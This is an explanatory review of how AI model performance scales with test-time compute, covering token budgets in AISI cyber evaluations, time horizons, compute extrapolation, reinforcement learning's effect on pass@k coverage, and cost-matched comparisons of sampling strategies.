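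AISI estimates that The Last Ones, a 32-step exercise from this work, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. In the later analysis by McFadyen and colleagues, three of the five models were still improving on it at 100 million tokens. The oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off at a low score, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had levelled off at a high one, with little left to gain.

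Measuring partial progress gives a smoother curve than measuring complete success. If an agent completes 8, 12 and then 16 of the 32 steps as its budget grows, its measured progress rises steadily while its success rate stays at zero.

### How newer models use larger budgets

Models from before November 2025 usually gained less from large budgets. AISI reports that these models lost track of their progress, failed to recover from mistakes and planned poorly, so extra tokens mostly raised the cost. Newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than was usual in cybersecurity tests. AISI cannot say exactly how much of this improvement came from the models rather than the software around them, but it compared models with the same type of software.

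McFadyen and colleagues divided the improvement between model generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, reliability is how often it solves those tasks, and efficiency is how few output tokens it needs to solve them. The analysis left out The Last Ones. Newer models had greater reach on all six remaining benchmarks and were more reliable on five. They were more efficient on four, with no significant saving in tokens on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

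Newer models' curves also tended to be steeper on the short cyber challenges, TerminalBench and FrontierMath, whereas greater efficiency alone would only shift a curve sideways. On Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, the slope had little relation to a model's age. The comparison covers only six models for most benchmarks. AISI notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

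### From success rates to time horizons

A log-linear trend in success rate can correspond to a much more impressive trend in time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. AISI estimated that, on its short cyber tasks, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the 80% time horizon of the best current models from roughly 2 hours to 14.

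Twenty times as many tokens therefore bought a horizon seven times as long. If the relation is a power law, its exponent is

ln 7 / ln 20 ≈ 0.65.

Each doubling of the token budget makes the time horizon about 57% longer. AISI also describes a recent model whose horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours over the same range of budgets, which gives an exponent of 0.60.

The power law is compatible with log-linear success rates. Suppose a benchmark's tasks take people between 1 minute and 10,000 minutes and are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale. Suppose also, for simplicity, that an agent completes every task up to its horizon and none beyond it. Starting from 2 hours and using the exponent of 0.65 gives these values:

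| Tokens per task | Time horizon | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 2 hours | 52% |
| 25 million | 8.9 hours | 68% |
| 250 million | 40 hours | 84% |

Each tenfold increase in budget adds 16 percentage points to the success rate and multiplies the horizon by about 4.5. Both columns describe the same agent. The success rate grows slowly because each additional 16 points come from tasks about 4.5 times as long as the previous ones. Whether the returns are disappointing depends on whether a user cares more about how many tasks the agent can complete or how long those tasks are.

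A similar conversion works for a single task with a continuous score, such as making a program faster. METR describes a measure that converts the agent's score into the amount a person would have to spend to match it. Suppose both scores rise logarithmically with spending, and each tenfold increase adds h points to the human score and a points to the agent's. The equivalent human spending then grows as the agent's spending to the power a/h. If the agent gains 10 points per tenfold increase and people gain 20, the exponent is 0.5.

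The AISI exponent is uncertain. Any two points fit a power law, so the figures for 2.5 million and 50 million tokens cannot show that the relation has this form or that it continues to 250 million. The estimates also need enough failures on long tasks to locate the 80% mark. METR quotes another AISI post as saying that success rates without the 2.5-million-token cap are too high to calculate time horizons. The 14-hour figure may therefore depend heavily on a few hard tasks and on the curve AISI fitted to them.

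The budget also affects how fast AI appears to improve. Using a budget of 2.5 million tokens, AISI had earlier estimated that the cyber time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A trend 60% steeper than a 4.7-month doubling time would double the time horizon about every 2.9 months.

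### Tokens and human working time

AISI also studied how the number of tokens a task requires grows with the time a human needs to complete it. For each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, it found the successful run that used the fewest tokens, across all models tested. The cyber tasks had runs by 11 models, and the software tasks, which came from METR, had runs by 20. The number of tokens in these runs grew as human time to the power of about 0.7 to 1.0.

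A task that takes a person seven times as long needs 3.9 times as many tokens if the exponent is 0.7, and seven times as many if it is 1. But extending the 80% horizon sevenfold took 20 times as many tokens, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.5.

The two findings measure different things. The successful run with the fewest tokens shows the least any agent has needed to complete the task once. Because it is the best of many runs by many models, a single lucky or especially efficient run sets the figure. A time horizon requires one model to succeed four times out of five within the budget, so the budget must also cover runs in which the model takes a wrong turn and recovers. Such detours are probably more common on long tasks. The fewest-token data also leave out tasks that no model has solved, which are likely to include those that need the most tokens.

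Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons that spending on AI tasks can rise. The tasks can be larger, which would also make them more expensive for people to do, or the AI can use more compute relative to what a person would cost for the same task. In the AISI example, the longer tasks account for a factor of 3.9 to 7 out of the 20. The remaining factor of about 3 to 5 is extra compute relative to the size of the task.

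A mathematics experiment shows how much the choice of successful cases affects the exponent. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* analyses 3,840 attempts by AI systems at 50 problems. For each problem, it divides all the tokens a system generated, including those in failed attempts, by the number of correct answers. It bases human time on the five fastest recorded solvers.

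In this analysis, the exponent was below 1 for 20 of the 25 systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.47), GPT-5.4 (0.64), Claude Opus 4.6 (0.72) and GPT-5.2 (0.81). An exponent above 1 would have matched the mathematician Timothy Gowers's suggestion that AI systems would scale worse than people as proofs get longer, because people are better at ruling out unpromising ideas.

However, these figures cover only problems that a system solved in at least half its attempts. Lowering that threshold to 25% raised GPT-5.4's exponent to 0.75, and raising it to 75% reduced the exponent to 0.51. Leaving out hard problems therefore makes token use appear to grow more slowly with human time. Including problems that a system almost never solves would probably raise the exponent further, but for those problems the number of tokens per correct answer depends on one or two lucky attempts.

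AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. Token use rises faster under this rule than AISI's own exponents suggest. With an exponent of 1, a 40-hour working week would need only 40 times as many tokens as an hour, so the rule gives only very rough magnitudes.

### Gains beyond the compute used in training

It is unclear why newer models can use budgets that older ones wasted. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for Forethought, Tillman (2026) proposes that many newer models have a new ability, which he calls compute extrapolation. Models learn to reason at length during reinforcement learning, where they work on tasks up to some length. More thinking helps a model without compute extrapolation only up to about that length, while a model with the ability keeps improving at lengths that hardly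 ever occurred in training.

Tillman defines the training limit, N, so that tasks using at most N of compute each account for 99% of the compute spent on training. This keeps a few exceptionally long training tasks from changing the result. He then describes the extrapolation by its ceiling and its slope. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope compares the actual gain beyond N with the gain expected from the curve below N. If f(x) is the curve fitted below N, the slope at a larger amount of compute x is the number p for which

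performance at x = f(N) + p·(f(x) − f(N)).

Suppose N is 100,000 tokens and accuracy rises by 20 points with every tenfold increase up to N, where it reaches 50%. Extending that line predicts 70% at a million tokens. If the model reaches 60%, it has gained half the predicted 20 points, so p is 0.5. If accuracy stops rising at 2 million tokens, which is 20 times N, the ceiling is 20. The value of p depends on the curve chosen for f. A curve that already bends downwards below N would predict less than 70% at a million tokens, so a result of 60% would give a higher p.

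Tillman believes early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 had little or no compute extrapolation. He thinks AI companies began to master it only in the year before November 2026, and perhaps only in some fields. He expects it to work best where a model can recognise partial progress, as in mathematics and cybersecurity. Better handling of long histories and cooperation between many agents could raise both the ceiling and the slope.

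The AISI results fit this account. Older models levelled off early on several benchmarks, while newer ones kept improving over tens of millions of tokens. AISI also cites MirrorCode, a test by Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. In that test, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on tasks that would take an engineer weeks, and made progress that its predecessors could not.

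According to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, using 10,000 agents and 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. Each agent used an average of 13 million tokens. A single agent working at the same speed would have needed about a century. Noam Brown, the OpenAI researcher whom Patel interviewed, says the purpose of using many agents is to avoid this wait, although they are less efficient because no single agent has the whole context.

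None of these results directly measures compute extrapolation. AI companies do not publish how much compute their models use per task in training, so outsiders do not know N. AISI can only compare its budgets with the usual budgets for evaluations, and a model may have trained on much longer tasks than those budgets allow. Longer training tasks would explain the improvement without any extrapolation.

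Even when N is known, a long run may consist of many short pieces. In the experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, a model could use at most 16,000 reasoning tokens each time the software called it, and the software condensed the history when it reached 130,000 tokens. Each piece may have been well within the range of training, with only the total length being new. A run can also keep improving because the model gets more chances, as when GPT-5.5's longer attempts at olympiad proofs behaved much like fresh ones. Tillman's definition requires the same method below and above N. A convincing test would show that a model with a known training limit does better in long runs than when the same number of tokens is divided among runs of length N.

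If gains stop near N, a company can estimate a model's highest ability from the longest tasks used in training. If they continue to a thousand times N, the model may have abilities that nobody saw during its development, and testing for dangerous ones becomes much more expensive. Tillman also expects compute extrapolation to bring the most impressive achievements sooner, since a company can pay for a very large run instead of waiting for the next model.

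### Reporting scores as curves

If a score is still rising when the test stops, it is a lower limit on what the model can do. Noam Brown, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* (2026), argues that reporting a single score therefore hides trends in both capability and safety. He proposes that developers publish performance as a function of compute and account for realistic large budgets in the frameworks they use to judge dangerous capabilities. AISI makes the same recommendation, as do McFadyen and colleagues.

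Many published scores omit the budget the model was given. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources of results, including papers, company announcements and leaderboards. Of these, 69% gave no token limit, 77% gave no time limit and 46% did not say how many answers a model could submit. Without this information, a reader cannot tell whether a low score is due to the model or to the limit.

The case for testing with large budgets is strongest for safety tests. A developer that measures a dangerous ability at 2 million tokens may conclude that a model is below its threshold, even though an attacker can buy 50 million tokens for a few dozen dollars. Falling prices make this worse, because a budget that is unrealistic when a model comes out may be ordinary a year later. For an everyday user who wants an answer within a minute, a score at a modest fixed budget may be more informative than the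 highest score a model can reach.

The long runs at the right-hand end of a curve are the most expensive, and a few late successes can change the curve's shape. The result also depends on the rules for feedback, repeated answers and memory, so two laboratories can publish different curves for the same model. AISI is trying to reduce the expense by forecasting results at large budgets from cheaper runs. It is also working on "minimum informative budgets" by checking at what point a larger budget stops enabling a model to complete new tasks.

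METR is more flexible about what to report. If performance hardly changes with spending, an ordinary score at a reasonable budget is enough. If performance keeps rising, another measure may summarise the trend better, such as the gain per tenfold increase in spending, the cost of reaching a fixed score, or the largest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as a person with the same amount of money. METR calls this budget the expenditure horizon.

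Suppose an agent scores 50 points on a task for $10 and gains 10 with every tenfold increase in spending, while a person scores 30 for $10 and gains 20. The agent leads until each has spent $1,000, when both score 70, and the person leads beyond that. The expenditure horizon is therefore $1,000. This measure uses the whole of both curves, but it is unstable when their slopes are similar. If the agent gained 18 points per tenfold increase, the horizon would be $100 billion. It has no finite value when the agent does better at every budget.

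## Coverage before and after reinforcement learning

Developers teach models to reason at length largely through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and a program checks the final answers or runs the code against tests. Training makes the tokens in correct attempts more likely and those in wrong attempts less likely. GRPO, a widely used version, compares each attempt's score with the average score for the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails.

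Reinforcement learning usually raises a model's single-attempt success rate. To find out whether it also lets the model solve new problems, researchers draw hundreds or thousands of samples from the base model (the model before this training) and from the trained one, then plot both coverage curves. With enough samples, the base model should catch up if training only makes existing solutions more likely, but stay behind if training adds new ones.

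### Curves that cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared coverage before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on six sets of problems, including GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024, with 128 or 1,024 samples per problem.

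The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, which includes many physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. Results were similar on programming and image questions.

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using 2,000 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH, and tested it on 821 other problems from that set and on MATH-500.

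| GRPO training steps | Omni-MATH test problems, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in coverage came later. The base model did not always lead at large k. The researchers compared six training algorithms. Three produced models that slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test problems, and all six did on MATH-500.

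A two-problem example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 1%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 45%. But the base model overtakes the trained one at 18 attempts, and at 1,000 attempts its coverage is almost 100%, compared with 55% for the trained model.

### Existing solutions or new ones

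Yue and colleagues concluded that training made the base model's existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, one of which the base model had missed.

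They also measured the perplexity, under the base model, of the trained model's answers to two AIME problems. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model, averaged over the text's tokens. The trained model's answers were about as predictable as the base model's more typical ones. However, this average can hide a rare but decisive step. In a 1,000-token answer, a single step with a probability of one in a million raises perplexity by only about 1.4%.

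Distillation trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one. Unlike the models trained with reinforcement learning, a distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had much higher coverage than its base model at every number of samples tested, so the comparison can detect added abilities.

No number of failed samples can show that the base model would never produce a solution, so calling a solution "new" after reinforcement learning can only mean that the base model didn't produce it within a stated number of attempts.

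### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

The base model's lead at large k could come partly from lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the responses that reached the correct answer on problems the models solved in less than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had done so for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six.

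Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked the reasoning on a larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a sample as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. They applied the usual unbiased pass@k formula to this count.

One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one and sometimes overtook it. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model led at every k up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model needed few samples to find valid solutions, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

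The training reward depends only on the final answer, but it can still favour valid reasoning. Suppose 20% of attempts reason correctly, and correct reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time while flawed reasoning does so 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.26. Attempts with correct reasoning score 0.64 above this on average and the others score 0.16 below, so training reinforces correct reasoning. It also reinforces flawed reasoning when the answer happens to be right. Wen and colleagues found that many correct answers to easy training problems still contained flawed reasoning after 180 training steps.

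An eight-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, and even rare mistakes by the judge matter because a single accepted sample is enough to count a problem as solved. The researchers reduced the risk of such mistakes by judging each solution several times and reading some of the hardest cases themselves. They found that lucky guesses inflate the base model's coverage on AIME. Guessing is a poor explanation for the programming results, though, because a whole program has to pass the tests.

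### Longer training and unfamiliar tasks

Many of these experiments trained models briefly and on one subject. ProRL, a 2025 method for prolonged reinforcement learning, was designed to train them for longer and on more subjects. It penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy and periodically updates that copy, so training can continue without the answers becoming too uniform.

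Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared the released ProRL models with their starting point, a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers included four of ProRL's developers. On three kinds of puzzle, including graph colouring and BoxNet, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of samples tested.

Results differed on other tasks. On a harder graph-colouring task, ProRL raised single-attempt success from 12% to 96%, but the starting model and the trained model both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting puzzle, ProRL raised single-attempt success from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model reached 40% and the trained model 30%.

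Of 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that the starting model never solved and failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Some of these changes are due to chance, because a model can easily miss a problem it solves about once in k attempts. But if training had no effect on coverage, gains and losses would be about equal, so training probably reduced coverage.

Training for longer may not help. *BroRL* (2025) reports that ProRL's scores stopped improving as training continued with 16 attempts per problem. With 512 attempts, scores rose again, but they ended only 0.7 to 1.4 points higher than with continued ProRL training.

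In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give the clearest example of a new ability. They invented a programming language based on Manufactoria, a game about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen solutions in earlier training. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of 100 test problems with 128 attempts at each. After training on 742 similar problems, it solved all of them.

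Before training, the model failed all 12,800 attempts, which suggests that its success rate was below about 0.02% and that a user would have needed thousands of attempts per solution. Ordinary pass-or-fail training did not work because there were no successes to reinforce. The researchers instead first rewarded programs for the share of tests they passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model succeeded less than 1% of the time, and then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

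### Why coverage can rise or fall

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that training models on mathematics sometimes lowered coverage and sometimes raised it. Most often, pass@1 rose and pass@1,024 fell, especially on mathematics tests. On BoxNet, however, Qwen3-14B's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the 48,000 mathematics problems reversed the direction of the change in coverage on CodeContests.

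The researchers compared the strategies Qwen3-14B used in 16 answers per question before and after training. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16. On one programming question, all 16 base model answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster binary search.

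These strategies may not have been new, since a strategy that appears in 5% of samples will be missing from a set of 16 about 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, changing how often each strategy in a fixed set appears can raise or lower coverage. Training makes the strategies that work on the training problems more common. Coverage on other problems rises if they need one of those strategies and it used to be rare, and falls if they need a strategy that training suppressed.

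Another explanation is that training continues on problems the model can already solve. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with eight attempts per problem. A problem the model solves one time in eight already has a pass@256 of almost exactly 100%, so more training on it can hardly raise coverage at 256 attempts, but it can make the model's answers more uniform. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

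When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Unlike GRPO, their method can learn from these problems because it makes the failed attempts less likely, which leaves more probability for other approaches. They then developed a version that gives most weight to unsolved problems and little or none to those the model solves. The table compares this version with REINFORCE, a standard method.

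| Test | Base model, pass@1 | Base model, pass@256 | REINFORCE, pass@256 | Weighted training, pass@1 | Weighted training, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 75.6% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 37.1% | 78.5% |
| Minerva | 24.4% | 80.9% | 72.4% | 37.1% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

Weighted training avoided the loss of coverage, but it barely raised pass@256 above the base model's on the first three tests. The ten-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to only three problems.

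The set of problems a model solves can also change while the total stays stable. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that GRPO training lost 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve and gained 5.4%. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) describes lost coverage as a risk of training on written solutions too, but Wu, Xuan and colleagues found that such training maintained or raised coverage on all six mathematics tests they used.

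### How training changes the slope

The coverage curve's slope at large k depends on how many problems have success rates close to zero, so it matters which problems training improves most. *Don't Let Gains FADE* analyses this with a simple description of how success rates change. It uses the log-odds of success, ℓ = ln(p / (1 − p)), and fits

ℓ after = Λ + ν · ℓ before + noise.

The shift, Λ, is the improvement that all problems share, and the stretch, ν, describes how the improvement varies with difficulty. If ν is 1, training multiplies the odds of success on every problem by the same factor. When success is rare, this has the same effect as multiplying the number of attempts, so the tail of the coverage curve moves sideways without changing slope. If ν is greater than 1, easier problems gain more and the curve becomes flatter.

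The table shows the effect of a shift that multiplies the odds by ten, with and without a stretch of 1.23, and leaves out the noise.

| Success rate before training | After training, ν = 1 | After training, ν = 1.23 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 91% |
| 5% | 34% | 21% |
| 0.5% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 0.05% | 0.50% | 0.09% |
| 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.005% |

The stretch makes problems harder than the last row even less likely to be solved. The gain turns into a loss at ℓ = −Λ/(ν − 1), which here is a success rate of about one in 22,000. With a stretch of 1.5, that rate would be one in 100. This is another way a base model can overtake a trained one at large k.

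The stretch depends on how much weight training gives to each problem. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, gives a problem with success rate p a weight of p(1 − p), so a problem with a 50% success rate counts about five times as much as one with 5%. Power α uses p(1 − p)^α, and with α = 2 the easier problem counts only about three times as much. MaxRL uses 1 − p, which gives the harder problem almost twice the weight of the easier one.

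The researchers tested these choices on SWE-bench Verified. If the failure rate after k attempts falls as k^(−b), a larger b means it falls faster. The starting model had a b of 0.39. Dr. GRPO reduced it to 0.34, with a fitted stretch of 1.23, while MaxRL reduced it only to 0.37 and Power α left it at 0.39. Halving the failure rate takes 5.9 times as many attempts when b is 0.39 and 7.7 times as many when it is 0.34.

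When training concentrates entirely on the hardest problems, the rare successes give a noisy signal, and some of the problems may be faulty. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, coverage at 100 attempts was highest with methods that gave the most weight to problems with success rates between 25% and 40%. The paper's own method, FADE, shifts this focus during training to match the model's current average success rate.

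A flatter curve might not cross the original one within any practical budget. On LiveCodeBench, Dr. GRPO raised a seven-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 15.2% to 37.4% and its pass@100 from 52.2% to 62.5%. FADE reached 40.7% and 68.2% on the same two measures. As a hypothetical example, if training halved the failure rate at some k but lowered b from 0.39 to 0.34, the starting model would catch up only at about a million times that k.

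### What training does to the returns

Reinforcement learning can train a model to solve a problem on its first attempt that it previously solved once in a thousand attempts. Extra attempts then have less to add. On the Omni-MATH problems that Yue and colleagues used for testing, each tenfold increase in attempts raised the base model's coverage by an average of 24 percentage points, compared with 15 after 450 training steps. On MATH-500, the average gain fell from 26 points to 8. Most of the decline came from higher coverage with a single attempt, since coverage at 256 attempts fell by only 5.2 points on Omni-MATH and 0.8 on MATH-500.

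Reinforcement learning can improve average accuracy by only about as much as giving the base model a second attempt. In experiments by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, pass@1 after GRPO training was about the same as the base model's pass@2 on three tests: 77.5% versus 76.2% on MATH-500, 39.6% versus 38.5% on OlympiadBench, and 10.8% versus 11.4% on AIME 2025. The gain can be much larger on unfamiliar tasks. On the harder graph-colouring task, the starting model would need at least 26 attempts to match the 96% that ProRL achieves in one, and more if the puzzles vary in difficulty.

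These equivalences assume that an oracle verifier picks out a correct answer from the base model's attempts, whereas the trained model's single answer needs no selection. With a reliable verifier and many attempts, the base model may solve more problems than the trained model, and using both can solve more still. On the 3,404 questions in the ProRL comparison, the trained model solved 2,436 at least once and the starting model solved 2,563. Together they solved 2,611, but with twice as many attempts.

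## Comparisons at equal cost

Extra attempts can close some of the gap between a model and its more heavily trained successor, but both attempts and training cost money. The same money could instead pay for a larger model or a better way of dividing attempts among problems. A rising curve shows that more test-time compute helps, but whether it is worth buying depends on what the alternatives would achieve for the same cost.

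### A small model many times or a large model once

Brown and colleagues compared three models on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite, using the same agent software for each. The prices are from 2024 and are now only of historical interest.

| Model | Attempts per issue | Cost per attempt | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | $0.0072 | 29.62% | $10.80 |
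| GPT-4o | 1 | $0.13 | 24.00% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | $0.17 | 26.70% | $51 |

DeepSeek solved the most issues and cost less than a third as much as either alternative. Its lead would have been larger at equal cost, because the $39 spent on GPT-4o would have paid for 18 DeepSeek attempts per issue. A curve of the kind Brown and colleagues fitted, drawn through DeepSeek's results at 1 and 250 attempts, gives coverage of about 37% at 18 attempts.

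In another respect, the comparison favoured DeepSeek, because it counted an issue as solved if any of the five attempts passed the project's tests. A user would need equally good tests to find the right attempt. With no tests, a user picking at random could expect only DeepSeek's single-attempt success rate of 15.9%, well below the rates of the other two models.

Brown and colleagues also compared two sizes of Llama 3 by counting FLOPs, or arithmetic operations. Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, plus an amount that grows with the length of the text. The 8-billion-parameter model can therefore make about nine attempts with the compute that the 70-billion-parameter model uses for one. At equal compute, the small model always had higher coverage on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F-MATH, while the large one almost always did better on CodeContests.

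The finding that curves within a model family differ mainly by a sideways shift would explain why the same model wins at nearly every budget. Each sample from the small model costs a ninth as much as one from the large model, so the small model is cheaper at every level of coverage if it always needs four times as many samples, and more expensive if it always needs 50 times as many.

FLOPs are only a rough measure of cost. Hardware can process many samples of the same prompt together, which is more efficient than handling requests one at a time, so the FLOP count may overstate the real cost of repeated sampling.

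### Matching the method to the question

A user who has chosen a model must still decide how to spend the budget on each question. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied this choice in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 and 500 questions from MATH. They sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved them.

One set of experiments used a process reward model, a verifier that scores each step of a solution as well as the final answer. It can guide a beam search, in which the model might write 16 possible first steps, keep the four with the highest scores, write four continuations of each, and repeat until the solutions are complete. In the alternative method, the model wrote complete answers independently, and the verifier was used only to choose among them.

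Beam search did better at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind. With more search, the model found more answers that the verifier overrated, including some only one or two steps long and others padded with repetitive steps. On the easier questions, a larger beam search lowered accuracy. It helped on moderately hard questions, and no method made much progress on the hardest fifth.

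In other experiments, Snell and colleagues trained the model to revise its work after seeing up to four of its earlier answers. Revision turned about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones, so the researchers used a verifier or a vote to choose among all the answers in a chain of revisions. With 128 answers per question, one long chain worked best for the easiest questions, and several shorter chains worked best for harder ones. The first answer to an easy question often needs only a small correction, whereas a hard question may need a different approach.

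Choosing the best method for each level of difficulty saved up to three-quarters of the compute. With revisions, 64 answers per question did better than 256 independent ones. With search, 16 answers did almost as well as 64. However, the researchers measured difficulty by drawing 2,048 samples per question, eight times the largest of these budgets, and did not count that compute. A user would need a way to judge difficulty in advance that takes much less compute.

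### One long run or several shorter ones

The choice is similar for agents, but on a larger scale. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run that could use a task's entire token budget with ten runs limited to a tenth of it each. They counted a task as solved if any run solved it.

| Benchmark | Total budget | One run | Ten runs | Budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10M tokens | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
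| Humanity's Last Exam | 5M tokens | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 10M tokens | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5M to 10M tokens |
| FrontierMath | 10M tokens | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9M to 10M tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30M tokens | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23M to 30M tokens |

Splitting the token budget across several runs helps once each run has enough tokens to reach a solution. A model can answer an exam question from memory in a few thousand tokens, so a tenth of the budget is enough for each run. On a software task, the agent first has to read the code and try things out, so splitting the budget ten ways can end every run before it solves the task.

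The budgets in this comparison are limits, and many single runs used much less. On Humanity's Last Exam, nearly all runs without feedback ended because the model kept repeating its answer. Ten runs therefore probably used more tokens than one, which may explain some of their advantage. A user would also need a way to tell which run succeeded.

Newer models gained less from splitting a fixed budget across several runs on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse with ten runs than with one, although that test had only 12 problems. A model that can recover from its mistakes has less reason to abandon a run, and starting again discards more useful progress.

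The answer can also change if time is the scarce resource. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the reasoning model s1.1-32B on MATH-500. For a given number of tokens, one long chain of reasoning was more accurate than a majority vote among shorter ones. But the shorter chains can run at the same time, so the vote reached the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster.

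### Moving on to other problems

A user with many problems and one budget must also decide which problem gets the next attempt. *More Bang for the Buck* compares two policies. In the first, the model keeps attempting one problem until it solves it, then moves to the next. In the second, called Reset-and-Discard, the model attempts every problem once, then starts another round with the problems it hasn't solved.

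Moving on to a new problem works better because a failure is evidence that a problem is hard. Suppose half the problems have a success rate of 50% and the other half 1%, and nobody knows which are which. A first attempt succeeds 25.5% of the time on average. After one failure, the chance that the next attempt at the same problem succeeds is 17.4%, and after five failures it is 2.6%, while a new problem still offers a 25.5% chance. The paper proves that moving on after every attempt is the best policy for independent attempts, whatever the distribution of difficulty.

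Staying on each problem until it is solved can take an enormous number of attempts when a few problems are very hard. A problem with success rate p takes 1/p attempts on average. If 1% of problems have a success rate of one in a million, they add 10,000 attempts to the average per problem. When the failure rate after k attempts falls as k^(−α) with α below 1, the average number of attempts per problem is infinite, and the number of problems solved grows only as the total number of attempts to the power α. With Reset-and-Discard and an unlimited supply of problems, the number solved grows in direct proportion to the total number of attempts.

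For a fixed set of N problems, the expected cost of n rounds is

N × [1 + (1 − pass@1) + (1 − pass@2) + … + (1 − pass@(n−1))]

attempts, because each round includes only the problems still unsolved. After those rounds, the model has solved N × pass@n problems.

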